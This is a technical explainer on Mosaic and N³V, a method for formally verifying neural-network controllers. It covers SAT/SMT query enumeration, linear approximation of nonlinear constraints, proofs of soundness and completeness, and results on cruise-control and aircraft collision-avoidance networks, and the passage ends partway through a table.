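```

A model here is an assignment of true and false to the atoms that makes the skeleton true. Blocking a combination means adding a clause that excludes it after the solver has found it, so that the next model is a new one. This blocking clause differs from a conflict clause, which excludes a combination that failed. Teuber and colleagues do not specify how their implementation skips the combinations it has already recorded, so the pseudocode assumes blocking clauses, a common method.

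*Disjoint Projected Enumeration for SAT and SMT without Blocking Clauses* (Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere, 2024) studies this kind of search in general. AllSMT is the problem of finding every satisfying assignment of an SMT formula, instead of just one. An enumeration is projected if it lists only the values that solutions give to a chosen set of variables, and disjoint if no complete assignment appears in it twice. Mosaic's outer loop is a projected enumeration over the linear input atoms, and it should also be disjoint.

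The formal definition of the result starts from a set called sat-atoms(p). Each member of this set is a combination of atoms and negated atoms, and a point satisfies p exactly when it satisfies everything in at least one member. In plain notation, the linear queries are

```
S1 = the set of all formulas
       i  and  ( lin(o1)  or  lin(o2)  or ... )
     where
       i            is the linear input-only part of a member of sat-atoms(p)
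       o1, o2, ...  are the members of sat-atoms(p and i)
       lin(o)       is the conjunction of the linear atoms in o
```

The published formula lets i range over combinations of all input atoms and then removes the nonlinear atoms. Taken literally, it would list the same tile twice whenever two combinations differ only in a nonlinear atom. The version above instead follows the accompanying text, which describes fixing only the linear input atoms and so avoids the duplicates.

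An early version of the paper, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), gives the surrounding program as a short algorithm. The program takes the pairs (q_l, q_n) one at a time and passes q_l to the reachability tool, which lists the counterexample regions. An SMT solver then checks each region against the exact conditions in q_n. The program returns "unsafe" at the first confirmed violation and "safe" if it finds none. For cruise control, at the coarsest approximation setting, Mosaic turns the query into 20 normalized queries with up to 10 unsafe cases each.

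### The five-case example, step by step

Besides the limits of the box, the five-case specification for the small network has one input atom, x1 ≤ 0, whose negation is x1 > 0. It has five output atoms: x5 ≥ 0, x5 ≤ -4, x5 ≤ -3, x5 ≥ -0.4 and x5 ≤ -0.2. The table below shows one possible run. Its second column lists only the atoms that make the specification true and leaves out the box, which is part of every model.

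| Step | SAT model | What Mosaic records | Blocking clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 ≤ 0, x5 ≥ 0 | tile x1 ≤ 0, case x5 ≥ 0 | ¬(x5 ≥ 0), temporary |
| 2 | x1 ≤ 0, x5 ≤ -4 | case x5 ≤ -4 | ¬(x5 ≤ -4), temporary |
| 3 | none with x1 ≤ 0 | first query complete | ¬(x1 ≤ 0), permanent |
| 4 | x1 > 0, x5 ≥ 0 | tile x1 > 0, case x5 ≥ 0 | ¬(x5 ≥ 0), temporary |
| 5 | x1 > 0, x5 ≤ -3 | case x5 ≤ -3 | ¬(x5 ≤ -3), temporary |
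| 6 | x1 > 0, x5 ≥ -0.4, x5 ≤ -0.2 | case -0.4 ≤ x5 ≤ -0.2 | ¬(x5 ≥ -0.4) ∨ ¬(x5 ≤ -0.2), temporary |
| 7 | none with x1 > 0 | second query complete | x1 ≤ 0, permanent |
| 8 | none | end of the enumeration | |

In step 3, the two temporary clauses have ruled out both ways the specification can be true when x1 ≤ 0, so the inner loop ends. Mosaic removes those clauses because x5 ≥ 0 is also an unsafe case on the other side of the cut, and step 4 must be able to find it. The permanent clauses from steps 3 and 7 contradict each other, which ends the outer loop.

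The result is

```
query 1:  box and x1 <= 0 and ( x5 >= 0  or  x5 <= -4 )
query 2:  box and x1 > 0  and ( x5 >= 0  or  x5 <= -3
                                or  (x5 >= -0.4 and x5 <= -0.2) )
```

These are the two grouped calls from the earlier comparison, which needed 5 region computations instead of 13. None of the eight enumeration steps involves the network. They treat x5 as a real number unconnected to x1 and x2, so each step needs only a SAT search and a little arithmetic. The heavy computation starts when the reachability tool receives the finished queries.

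### Keeping the enumeration manageable

In the example, the six atoms have 64 possible assignments, and 50 of them make the skeleton true. Only 6 of those 50 are possible for real numbers. The other 44 contain contradictions such as x5 ≥ 0 together with x5 ≤ -4. With 112 atoms, as in the largest collision-avoidance queries, a solver could not finish checking every assignment that makes the skeleton true in practice.

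Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V, which uses the SAT solver PicoSAT for the skeleton and Z3 for the arithmetic. N³V uses several techniques to shorten the enumeration.

With **incremental solving**, the SAT solver keeps running between models instead of starting again for each one. According to *Exploiting Partial Assignments in Optimization Modulo Theories* (Masina and Sebastiani, 2025), an SMT solver with an incremental interface can add and remove clauses like a stack and keep most of what it has learned. This suits nested loops. Mosaic can add a tile and its temporary clauses, finish the inner loop, and then remove both while keeping the conflict clauses that depend on neither.

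N³V checks combinations of atoms for arithmetic contradictions throughout the search. It also gives the SAT solver clauses in advance that state how linear atoms depend on each other. In the example, four facts are enough: x5 ≤ -4 implies x5 ≤ -3; x5 ≤ -3 rules out x5 ≥ -0.4; if x5 ≥ -0.4 is false, then x5 ≤ -0.2 is true; and x5 ≤ -0.2 rules out x5 ≥ 0. As clauses, these facts reduce the 32 assignments of the output atoms to the 6 that real numbers allow, so the SAT solver never produces an impossible one.

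When a combination fails, the arithmetic solver returns only the atoms that contradict each other, called an **unsatisfiable core**, which keeps the conflict clauses short. In Mosaic, short clauses can also be reused across tiles. For example, a clause that names only x5 ≥ 0 and x5 ≤ -4 stays valid for every other tile because it doesn't mention the inputs.

N³V also caches the combinations that the arithmetic check found satisfiable, so that it doesn't check them again. For example, the first model in an inner loop can be the one that the outer loop has just checked.

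A model often contains atoms that make no difference, and a partial model leaves such atoms out. In step 1, once x1 ≤ 0 and x5 ≥ 0 are true, the specification is true whatever the values of the other four atoms, so the partial model with just those two atoms stands for 2^4 = 16 complete assignments. Masina and Sebastiani describe a basic procedure for finding a partial model. It starts from a complete assignment and goes through the atoms in turn, dropping each one if every clause is still true without it. The order of the atoms can affect how many it drops. In one of their examples, dropping two unnecessary constraints enlarges the region that an assignment describes, raising the largest possible x from 3 to 6. Larger regions help Mosaic because it needs fewer of them to cover the input space. Partial models also shorten the lists of unsafe cases. With complete models, the second query in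 the example would have four cases instead of three, since x5 ≤ -4 and -4 < x5 ≤ -3 would count separately.

The collision-avoidance networks have nine outputs, and the natural way to state which is the highest is to compare them in pairs. A solver given these comparisons may list every possible ranking of the outputs, and there are 362,880 of them. Teuber and colleagues therefore also introduced a single atom for the statement that a given output is the largest. This leaves only nine possibilities, because the order of the other eight outputs doesn't affect the advisory.

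### Why no violation is lost

Proposition 9 in the paper states that the specification p is equivalent to the disjunction of all pairs that Mosaic returns:

```
p   is equivalent to   (q_l1 and q_n1)  or  (q_l2 and q_n2)  or ...
```

The proof must show that a point, meaning a value for every input and output, satisfies p exactly when it satisfies one of the pairs. A point that satisfies p makes each atom either true or false, and by the definition of sat-atoms it satisfies every atom in at least one of the listed combinations. The linear input part of that combination is a tile, the inner loop for this tile has recorded a case that matches the remaining linear atoms, and q_n contains a combination that matches all of them, so the point satisfies one of the pairs. Conversely, a point that satisfies a pair satisfies one of the combinations in q_n, and Mosaic included only combinations that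 make p true.

For this second direction, q_n must contain whole combinations, not just their nonlinear atoms. Suppose the specification is (x5 ≥ 0 and n1) or (x5 ≤ -4 and n2), where n1 and n2 are nonlinear conditions. If Mosaic kept one list of output cases and a separate list "n1 or n2", a point with x5 ≥ 0 that satisfies only n2 would satisfy both lists without being a violation. The published definition of q_n keeps the linear atoms with the nonlinear ones, so n1 counts only when x5 ≥ 0 and n2 only when x5 ≤ -4.

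The reachability tool receives only q_l. Leaving out q_n can only enlarge the set of points that count as unsafe, so if the tool finds no violation of any q_l, p has none either. When the specification has no nonlinear atoms, as in the example, it is equivalent to the linear queries alone.

### Whether tiles can overlap

Proposition 10, which the paper calls flatness, states that no input lies in two different tiles. This holds because every combination in sat-atoms(p) fixes each atom of p as either true or false, so two different tiles must assign opposite values to at least one atom, and no input can satisfy both an atom and its negation.

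The proof relies on the claim that every combination fixes every atom. The definition of sat-atoms doesn't require this, and an example in the same appendix contradicts it. For the formula x > 0 ∨ ¬(y > 0), Teuber and colleagues list the combinations {x > 0} and {¬(x > 0), ¬(y > 0)}, but {x > 0} doesn't fix the atom y > 0. N³V also deliberately uses partial models to save work. The proof as written therefore doesn't cover the procedure they describe.

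The gap matters because the definition permits any set of combinations that describes p correctly, and some of these sets produce overlapping tiles. Suppose that the small network's unsafe behaviour is

```
( x1 > 0  or  x2 <= 0 )  and  x5 >= 0
```

The combinations {x1 > 0, x5 ≥ 0} and {x2 ≤ 0, x5 ≥ 0} describe this formula correctly. But their tiles, x1 > 0 and x2 ≤ 0, overlap in the quarter of the box where x1 is positive and x2 is not, so the reachability tool would analyse that quarter twice.

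Blocking clauses can keep tiles from overlapping even when the tiles do not fix every atom, though the paper does not give this argument. After finishing a tile t, Mosaic adds a clause stating that at least one atom of t is false. Every later model must satisfy this clause, which a partial model can do only by containing the negation of some atom of t. That atom is linear and involves only inputs, so its negation becomes part of the later tile. The two tiles therefore cannot overlap, because one contains an atom and the other contains its negation, as in the published proof.

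The argument depends on two conditions. First, the permanent clause must contain only the atoms of the tile. Many enumeration programs block the whole model, including its output atoms, so a later model could satisfy the clause by changing an output atom and return the same tile. Second, the solver must check the blocking clauses as well as the original formula when it shortens a model. In the example above, after Mosaic has blocked the tile x1 > 0, the next complete model makes x1 > 0 false and x2 ≤ 0 true. If the solver checks only the original formula, it can drop the atom about x1 and return the tile x2 ≤ 0, which overlaps the first. Checking the blocking clause too forces it to keep that atom, so the second tile is "x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0", which doesn't overlap the first.

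Partial tiles also affect the inner loop. For example, in the specification "x5 ≥ 0, or x1 > 0 and x5 ≤ -3", the partial model x5 ≥ 0 contains no input atom, so the tile is the whole box. The inner loop then finds the remaining case and must keep its input condition, giving "x1 > 0 and x5 ≤ -3". The definition of S1 allows this because lin(o) includes any linear atom, and a normalized query may contain inputs in its disjunction. An implementation that stored only the output atoms would also report x5 ≤ -3 as unsafe for negative x1.

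Whether N³V meets these conditions is unclear from the published description. It could also make them unnecessary by fixing all the linear input atoms and using partial models only for the output cases. The published proof would then apply unchanged, but there would be more tiles. Even if Proposition 10 failed, it would not lead to a wrong verdict, because the proof of Proposition 9 doesn't use disjointness. Overlapping tiles would only cause some of the repeated work that Mosaic is meant to avoid.

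Spallitta and colleagues point out that an enumeration may need exponentially many blocking clauses, which take up memory and slow down propagation. They instead use chronological backtracking, in which the solver flips its most recent decision after each solution and searches in a fixed order, so it can't return to an assignment it has already covered. Their solver TabularAllSMT combines this with clause learning and projection, which makes it a plausible replacement for Mosaic's outer loop. The benefit would probably be small here. Mosaic discards the temporary clauses after each tile and keeps one permanent clause per tile, and a SAT solver can handle tens of thousands of clauses with far less computation than a reachability tool needs to analyse the same number of tiles.

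### DPLL(T) as a special case

Teuber and colleagues present Mosaic as a generalization of DPLL(T). If Mosaic labelled every atom as a linear input constraint, even those that are not, each tile would be a complete conjunction of the kind that DPLL(T) passes to its theory solver, and the inner loop would have nothing left to collect. On the five-case specification, this labelling produces five tiles, including "x1 ≤ 0 and x5 ≥ 0", and therefore the same five calls as before.

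Mosaic corresponds to DPLL(T) used as an enumerator. DPLL(T) usually stops at the first conjunction that the theory solver accepts, whereas Mosaic lists them all. The difference is small for a safe network, because the reachability tool rejects every conjunction and the search must run to the end anyway.

It is also possible to go the other way and label only the limits of the box as input constraints. Mosaic then returns a single query, with every other atom in its disjunction. For the small network, the three labellings compare as follows, assuming an exact analysis:

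| Atoms that Mosaic treats as input constraints | Reachability calls | Region computations |
|---|---|---|
| the box | 1 | 3 |
| the box and x1 ≤ 0 | 2 | 5 |
| all atoms | 5 | 13 |

The single query is the best choice by this count, but the count leaves out both the precision that an approximate analysis gains on smaller regions and the number of tests. With a single query, the tool would have to test each finished star against every unsafe case, including those that apply to a different part of the input space. That takes 15 tests here instead of 13. In a specification with thousands of tiles, the tool would test each star against thousands of irrelevant cases. Mosaic's labels limit each star's tests to the cases for its own tile.

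### What grouping does not prevent

Grouping removes repeated calls for the same inputs, but a specification with many input conditions still has many tiles. In the aircraft study, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries. Teuber and colleagues describe the decomposition as minimal, but only in the sense that the tiles do not overlap, and fewer tiles might also have covered the input space. Their worst-case running time estimate still contains a factor of 2^M for a query with M atoms.

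As with activation regions, geometry usually keeps the number of tiles far below that. The arithmetic check rejects every combination of input atoms that no input satisfies, so each tile contains at least one input. If the input space has three dimensions and each atom cuts it along a plane, forty cuts produce at most 10,701 pieces, and eighty produce at most 85,401, about eight times as many. Approximating nonlinear atoms adds more cuts.

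Some cuts are unnecessary. The specification "x1 ≤ 0 and x5 ≥ 0, or x1 > 0 and x5 ≥ 0" is equivalent to x5 ≥ 0, so one query on the whole box would be enough. But a solver that simplifies formulas clause by clause may not make this simplification. Once x5 ≥ 0 is true, "x1 ≤ 0 or x1 > 0" remains, and the solver still assigns x1 ≤ 0 a value to make it true. This produces two tiles with the same unsafe outputs. Spallitta and colleagues distinguish this kind of evaluation from entailment, which holds when every completion of a partial assignment satisfies the formula. An entailment test would find the single tile but takes more computation. It would be worthwhile for Mosaic if the additional SAT work took less time than the reachability calls it saved.

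Tiles can also share activation regions. Proposition 10 concerns individual inputs, so it does not stop the tool from computing the same affine function in several tiles, as happens on the two sides of the cut at x1 = 0. If a specification divides an area where the network is affine into a hundred tiles, the tool has to propagate a hundred stars through every layer and gets the same affine function each time.

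## How are nonlinear constraints handled without losing exact answers?

A car braking at a constant deceleration B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to lose a relative speed v, so a safe distance p must satisfy p ≥ v²/(2B). The boundary of this condition is a parabola, but reachability tools accept only regions with flat sides.

Teuber and colleagues add linear approximations of the nonlinear conditions to the queries Mosaic passes to the tool. If Mosaic left those conditions out entirely, a "safe" verdict would still be correct, but the tool would report many violations that aren't real. The approximations prevent many of these false alarms, and an SMT solver then checks the violations the tool still reports against the exact conditions.

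### Adding linear approximations

Each nonlinear atom receives two linear formulas, which only need to be valid within bounded ranges of the variables. The over-approximation is true wherever the atom is true, and possibly in other places too. The under-approximation is true only where the atom is true, but it may miss some of those places. Mosaic keeps the atom and links it to the two formulas by implications:

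```
query  and  (atom ⇒ over)  and  (under ⇒ atom)
```

A query with several nonlinear atoms gets one such pair of implications for each.

In the cruise-control study B is 100, so the atom is p ≥ v²/200. For speeds between 0 and 100, Teuber and colleagues give this under-approximation as an example:

```
under:  (v > 50  and  p >= 50)    or  (v <= 50  and  p >= 12.5)
```

It is valid because 100²/200 = 50 and 50²/200 = 12.5. A distance of 50 is enough for any speed up to 100, and a distance of 12.5 is enough for any speed up to 50. (In practice v can also be negative, which requires a more complicated approximation.) The same two numbers give an over-approximation, since a car faster than 50 always needs more than 12.5:

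```
over:   (v > 50  and  p >= 12.5)  or  (v <= 50  and  p >= 0)
```

Together they divide the possible situations into three zones:

| Zone | under | over | p ≥ v²/200 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enough distance for every speed in the range | true | true | true | v = 80, p = 60 |
| the band between the approximations | false | true | true or false | v = 60, p = 20 (true); v = 80, p = 20 (false) |
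| too little distance for every speed in the range | false | false | false | v = 80, p = 10 |

The implications hold for every p and v in the permitted ranges, so adding them doesn't change which points satisfy the query. They link the nonlinear atom to linear constraints in the Boolean skeleton, where it would otherwise be a true/false variable with no such link. If the SAT solver makes the atom true, propagation makes "over" true, and if it makes the atom false, propagation makes "under" false. Mosaic can then drop the nonlinear atom from the query it sends to the reachability tool while keeping a linear version of what the atom required.

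Cruise control needs both implications. Every state in Inv must satisfy the distance condition, so the over-approximation limits which inputs the tool has to analyse. A violation also requires some of the acceleration conditions to fail, and the under-approximation supplies the linear constraint for those.

### Why one approximation serves all tiles

Mosaic could instead approximate the atoms separately for each tile. Suppose one tile requires p ≥ v²/200 and another requires the opposite. The first tile would grow to the whole over-approximation and the second to everything outside the under-approximation, so both would contain the band between the two approximations.

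On the square where v and p each range from 0 to 100, the first tile would cover an area of 9,375 and the second 3,125. These add up to 12,500, but the square's area is 10,000, so the tool would analyse a quarter of the square twice. More nonlinear atoms increase this duplication. A point that lies in the bands of five atoms could belong to 2^5 = 32 tiles, one for each combination of truth values.

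With a single global approximation, "over" and "under" consist of linear atoms that the whole query shares, and Mosaic uses them to bound tiles like any other linear atoms. The band becomes one or more separate tiles, each listing the unsafe cases for both truth values of the nonlinear atom. Mosaic propagates each of these tiles only once. The exact check later uses the accompanying formula q_n to match each case to its truth value.

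The approximation adds atoms to the query, and each atom can cut existing tiles. In the example, the new cuts are at v = 50, p = 12.5 and p = 50. A finer approximation shrinks the band but adds more cuts, so it doesn't always shorten the total running time.

### Where the bounds come from

The steps in the braking example are easy to check but coarse. Sloping lines follow the parabola more closely. A secant, which joins two points on the curve, lies above the parabola between those points, while a tangent lies below it everywhere. Two secants that meet at v = 50 and two tangents that touch the curve at v = 25 and v = 75 give these bounds:

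| Speed | The atom is true if | The atom is true only if |
|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 50 | p ≥ 0.25·v | p ≥ 0.25·v - 3.125 |
| v > 50 | p ≥ 0.75·v - 25 | p ≥ 0.75·v - 28.125 |

The band is now 3.125 high at most and covers about 3% of the square, compared with 25% for the steps.

N³V computes its bounds with a method based on OVERT (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), an algorithm for verifying network-controlled systems over a limited number of time steps. OVERT first rewrites an expression as a series of simple equations, each with only one operation or one function of a single variable. It then replaces every nonlinear function with an upper and a lower bound made of straight segments, choosing the points where segments meet to minimize the area between the bound and the function. For two secants on the parabola, the best meeting point is halfway, at v = 50.

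The bounds remain valid even if this optimization is inaccurate, because a secant of a convex function lies on or above the function between its endpoints, wherever those endpoints are. OVERT also shifts each bound away from the function by a small margin to guard against rounding errors. Using more segments tightens the bounds but makes the resulting problem larger.

In the cruise-control condition p + v·T + a·T²/2 > (v + a·T)²/(2B), substituting w = v + a·T leaves w² as the only nonlinear part, which OVERT can bound like the parabola above. The specification also contains the product of distance and acceleration, which is harder to handle because it has two variables. OVERT shifts both variables so that their logarithms exist, then rewrites the product x·y as exp(log(x) + log(y)). This replaces one product with three nonlinear functions, each with its own approximation error. *Polyhedral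 Enclosures* (2025) introduces a later algorithm, OvertPoly, which encloses nonlinear functions in polyhedra and encodes them as mixed-integer programs.

OVERT's bounds can contain maxima and minima of linear functions, which N³V has to turn into plain linear constraints. If the pieces of a bound meet at a fixed value of one variable, N³V splits the constraint into two cases at that value. If the boundary between the pieces depends on several variables, it replaces the maximum of two functions with a single linear function that lies above both. This function equals the larger of the two at the points where they differ most. For example, x and 2 - 2x differ most at the ends of the interval from 0 to 1, and the line through the larger value at each end is 2 - x. (The constant printed in the paper's lemma has a wrong index and would give 2/3 - x here, which is too low. The equations in the proof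 of the lemma give the correct line.)

### Testing a whole region exactly

A counterexample to the linear query may be spurious, meaning that it violates the approximate conditions but not the real ones. The small network shows how this happens. Suppose its behaviour is unsafe when

```
x1² + x2² <= 3   and   x5 >= -0.75
```

Tangents give the lower bounds |x1| - 0.25 for x1² and 2·|x2| - 1 for x2². Their sum can be at most 3 if the first condition holds, so the linear query is

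```
|x1| + 2*|x2| <= 4.25   and   x5 >= -0.75
```

where the absolute values are shorthand for four linear inequalities. The input (1, 1.5) satisfies this query, because 1 + 3 = 4 and the network returns exactly -0.75. It doesn't satisfy the original condition, because 1² + 1.5² = 3.25.

Rejecting this one point proves little, since an input next to it might be a real violation. Testing points one at a time would never finish, because a region contains infinitely many. Teuber and colleagues instead test the entire counterexample region, the polytope of inputs around the counterexample on which the network equals one affine map. At (1, 1.5) both hidden neurons are on, so the region and the map are

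```
region:  -0.5*x1 + 0.5*x2 + 1 >= 0   and   x1 + x2 - 1 >= 0
map:     x5 = 1.5*x1 + 0.5*x2 - 3
```

An SMT solver can combine these with the original conditions and the limits of the box. The formula contains no ReLUs, and substituting the map for x5 leaves only two unknowns, x1 and x2. The condition x5 ≥ -0.75 becomes x2 ≥ 4.5 - 3·x1. For inputs in the box that satisfy this inequality, x1² + x2² is at least 3.25, reached at the point (1, 1.5). This exceeds the limit of 3, so the formula is unsatisfiable and Mosaic can discard the whole region. In the other two activation regions x5 never exceeds -1, so the network is safe. If the limit were 3.5, the same test would find a real violation.

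Lemma 12 in the paper states the test in general. Let z be the inputs, x+ the outputs, ι the region and ω its affine map. For a pair (q_l, q_n) from Mosaic, the region contains a real violation of the pair exactly when this formula is satisfiable:

```
η  =  q_l(z, x+)  and  q_n(z, x+)  and  z in ι  and  x+ = ω(z)
```

The proof uses the fact that the network g equals ω on ι. The last two parts of η are therefore true exactly when z is an input in the region and x+ is the network's output for z. The first two parts are then true exactly when this input and output violate the pair.

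Teuber and colleagues emphasize that the size of η doesn't depend on the size or architecture of the network, which is true of the number of unknowns. Since x+ = ω(z) gives each output as an affine expression in the inputs, the solver can eliminate the outputs and needs at most one unknown per input. In the aircraft study, three quantities vary: the relative height, the aircraft's vertical speed and the time until a possible collision. A direct encoding of the network would also contain 270 ReLUs.

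The claim is less accurate for the formula's length, because the description of ι can contain one inequality for each ReLU. The small network has two such inequalities, and the aircraft networks could have up to 270. These inequalities are linear and many are usually redundant, so they add far less difficulty than the ReLUs would.

Since the SMT test is exact, Mosaic could omit the linear approximations and still return correct answers, but it would have to test many more regions. On the larger cruise-control network, N³V filtered out 5,658 spurious regions without the approximations and 1,889 with the coarsest setting.

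### Finding every counterexample region

The exact test can prove safety only if Mosaic applies it to every region that contains a counterexample to the linear query. Finding that one region is spurious doesn't rule out a real counterexample in another, so the reachability tool has to keep searching after the first counterexample it finds.

Tools based on star sets can list the regions in one pass, because each finished star of an exact analysis describes one activation region and its affine map. N³V uses nnenum this way and collects every star that meets an unsafe case of the query.

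Other tools return only one counterexample at a time. Teuber and colleagues also describe a procedure that works with any complete verifier for linear queries:

1. The verifier looks for a counterexample to the linear query. If none exists, the list of regions is complete.
2. The procedure runs the network on the counterexample and records which ReLUs are on. It then propagates a star along those activations without splitting it, which gives the region and the affine map.
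3. It excludes this region from the query and returns to the first step.

Every round excludes a full activation region, and the number of regions is finite, so the procedure must end. However, every round calls the verifier again, which brings back some of the repeated analysis that Mosaic is designed to avoid. The inputs that remain after an exclusion also usually don't form a convex region, which makes later queries more complicated.

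The listed regions contain every counterexample to the linear query, but they can also contain harmless inputs. In the small network, the region where both neurons are on includes the harmless input (0, 1.5), for which x5 is only -2.25. The formula η therefore has to repeat q_l, even though the reachability tool has already checked it. For the same reason, a region that passes the SMT test contains at least one real violation, but it can also contain safe inputs. To find exactly which inputs are unsafe, an engineer has to apply the conditions in η to the region as well.

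### Why the answers are exact

Theorem 3 states that the complete procedure returns "unsafe" if and only if there is an input z such that z and g(z) lie within the given ranges and satisfy the original query. The proof combines the properties of the individual steps.

Suppose an input z violates the property. Within the ranges, the linearized query is equivalent to the original, so z still satisfies it. By Proposition 9, z and g(z) satisfy at least one pair (q_l, q_n). They therefore satisfy q_l, so z lies in one of the regions that the enumeration returns for q_l. On that region the affine map gives the network's true output, so η is satisfiable. The SMT solver confirms the region, and the procedure returns "unsafe". The procedure is therefore sound, meaning that it never misses a violation.

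For the other direction, suppose the procedure returns "unsafe". Then the SMT solver found values that satisfy η for some region. These values are an input in the region and the network's actual output for it, and together they satisfy q_l and q_n. By Proposition 9 and the equivalence of the linearized query, they also satisfy the original query, so the violation is real.

Completeness also requires the procedure to finish. A query has finitely many atoms, so Mosaic returns finitely many pairs, and each pair has finitely many counterexample regions. Each SMT test finishes because the theory of polynomial constraints over the real numbers is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether such a formula can be true.

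The theorem has three conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. Otherwise it wouldn't divide into finitely many regions with an affine map on each. This condition covers ReLU networks, leaky ReLUs and max-pooling, but excludes sigmoid and tanh.
- The query must consist of polynomial constraints. OVERT can also bound functions such as sine and the exponential, but the guarantee that the SMT test finishes applies only to polynomials.
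- All inputs and outputs must have bounded ranges, because the linear approximations are valid only within them. The verdict therefore doesn't cover situations outside these ranges.

In the aircraft study, the linear approximations alone produced spurious counterexamples for the network that takes over after the advisory "do not climb". N³V could prove this network safe only with the exact SMT test. Teuber and colleagues conclude that an earlier method for these networks, which relied on hand-made linear approximations, is not precise enough to prove safety.

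In practice the SMT solver may take too long, even though it would finish eventually. For a controller that steers an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind, Teuber and colleagues limited each SMT test to four seconds. N³V took 4.1 hours to list every region that could be unsafe, and it confirmed violations in 72 of them. Such a time limit preserves soundness if the program keeps every undecided region on the list, but it gives up completeness, because some of those regions may be harmless. The theorem also assumes that networks compute with exact real numbers, but real implementations make rounding errors, as Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) point out in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*.

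### What the worst case looks like

Let M be the number of atoms in the query, N the number of ReLUs and I the number of network inputs. Teuber and colleagues compare Mosaic's worst case with that of encoding the entire network as one polynomial formula:

```
Mosaic:            O( 2^(M + N + 2^I) )
direct encoding:   O( 2^(M + 2^(N + I)) )
```

Both estimates assume that the solver uses cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It divides the space of all unknowns into cells on which no polynomial changes sign, and tests one point from each cell. For V unknowns, its running time can grow as 2^(2^V). Mosaic may make up to 2^M queries with up to 2^N counterexample regions each, and every region needs an SMT test with I unknowns, so the total running time can grow as 2^(M + N + 2^I). In the direct encoding, each ReLU adds another unknown, so N appears in the double exponent.

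The aircraft study has up to 112 atoms, 270 ReLUs and three varying inputs. Mosaic's exponent is therefore 112 + 270 + 8 = 390, while the direct encoding's exponent has 83 digits. Even 2^390 steps would be impossible to run, but N³V finished because only a tiny fraction of the possible queries and regions occurred.

The advantage depends on the network having few inputs. With the same M and N, Mosaic's exponent grows as follows:

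| Inputs (I) | 2^I | M + N + 2^I |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 390 |
| 5 | 32 | 414 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,406 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,958 |

With nine or more inputs, the term for the SMT test is larger than the other two combined. A network that reads a small 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, and the worst-case bound is useless at that size. The bound for the direct encoding is even worse, but neither bound gives any assurance that the calculation would finish. Controllers for vehicles and aircraft are a better fit because they often read only a few physical quantities.

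These formulas leave out several factors. Teuber and colleagues treat the other influences on the decomposition's running time, including the highest power in the polynomials, as constants. The number of inequalities also affects the running time, and it can grow with N because each ReLU may add one to the description of a region. Linearization also adds atoms, so M should include the approximations. But many SMT tests are much easier than the bound implies. For example, if the nonlinear conditions hold throughout a region, any counterexample to the linear query in that region is a real one.

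## How much work does the grouping save in practice?

In Teuber and colleagues' experiments, grouping reduced the number of reachability calls by a factor of 3.4 to 5.8. They report no run without grouping, so the time it saved is unknown. The gap between their best-known figures, 39 trillion possible queries and about 19,000, is mostly due to a different part of the procedure.

N³V, the implementation of Mosaic, ran on a laptop processor, with nnenum using several cores and the rest of the program using one. All times below are wall-clock times from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

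The queries come from VerSAILLE, a method introduced in the same paper. An engineer first models the physical system and its permitted control actions in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, the engineer then proves that the system stays safe whichever permitted actions the controller takes. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, excludes collisions, and still holds after any permitted action and the motion that follows. VerSAILLE's query describes a situation where the invariant holds but the network chooses a forbidden action. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a simple example. A car at position p must keep p > 0, and its controller chooses a new speed v at least every T seconds.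 The invariant is p > 0 and the permitted speeds are those with p + T·v > 0, so the query is "p > 0 and p + T·v ≤ 0". If no input satisfies the query, every decision preserves the invariant. By induction, the system then stays safe with no time limit.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The largest experiment uses the VCAS networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network handles the situations that follow one particular advisory. An advisory is unsafe if it can lead to a near mid-air collision. Teuber and colleagues took the control model and its invariant from an earlier proof about ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing.

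They analysed encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. The relative height could be up to 8,000 feet in either direction, the pilot's own vertical speed up to 100 feet per second in either direction, and the time to a possible collision between 6 and 40 seconds. N³V returned these results:

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Total time | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample |
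|---|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
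| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

An engineer who only needed a verdict would have had one within 84 minutes for every network. The remaining hours went into listing the other counterexample regions. In one violation, the previous advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the network then advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. A near mid-air collision occurs six seconds later. Only the proof for "do not climb" needed the exact SMT test.

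The two safe verdicts don't establish that VCAS as a whole is safe. They cover only cases where the other aircraft flies level, and they leave out the advisory "clear of conflict". A partial analysis that allowed the other aircraft to climb or descend found counterexamples for both networks. A new advisory also makes the system switch to a different network, so it can move from a safe network to an unsafe one.

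The unsafe verdicts have limits too. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes VCAS as an open-source proof of concept inspired by early ACAS X prototypes, so its faults are not evidence about the system that aircraft will carry. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) points out that the formal models of ACAS X depend on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts. Any verdict that uses such a model depends on the same assumptions.

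### Counting the queries

Teuber and colleagues compare three counts for each specification, all at the coarsest approximation setting. The first is the number of true/false assignments to the linear atoms that satisfy the Boolean skeleton, ignoring arithmetic. The second is the number of unsafe cases that remain after removing arithmetic contradictions, which equals the number of reachability calls N³V would make if it sent each case separately. The third is the number of grouped queries N³V actually generates. The last column below divides the second count by the third.

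| Specification | Assignments that satisfy the skeleton | Separate cases | Grouped queries | Cases per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
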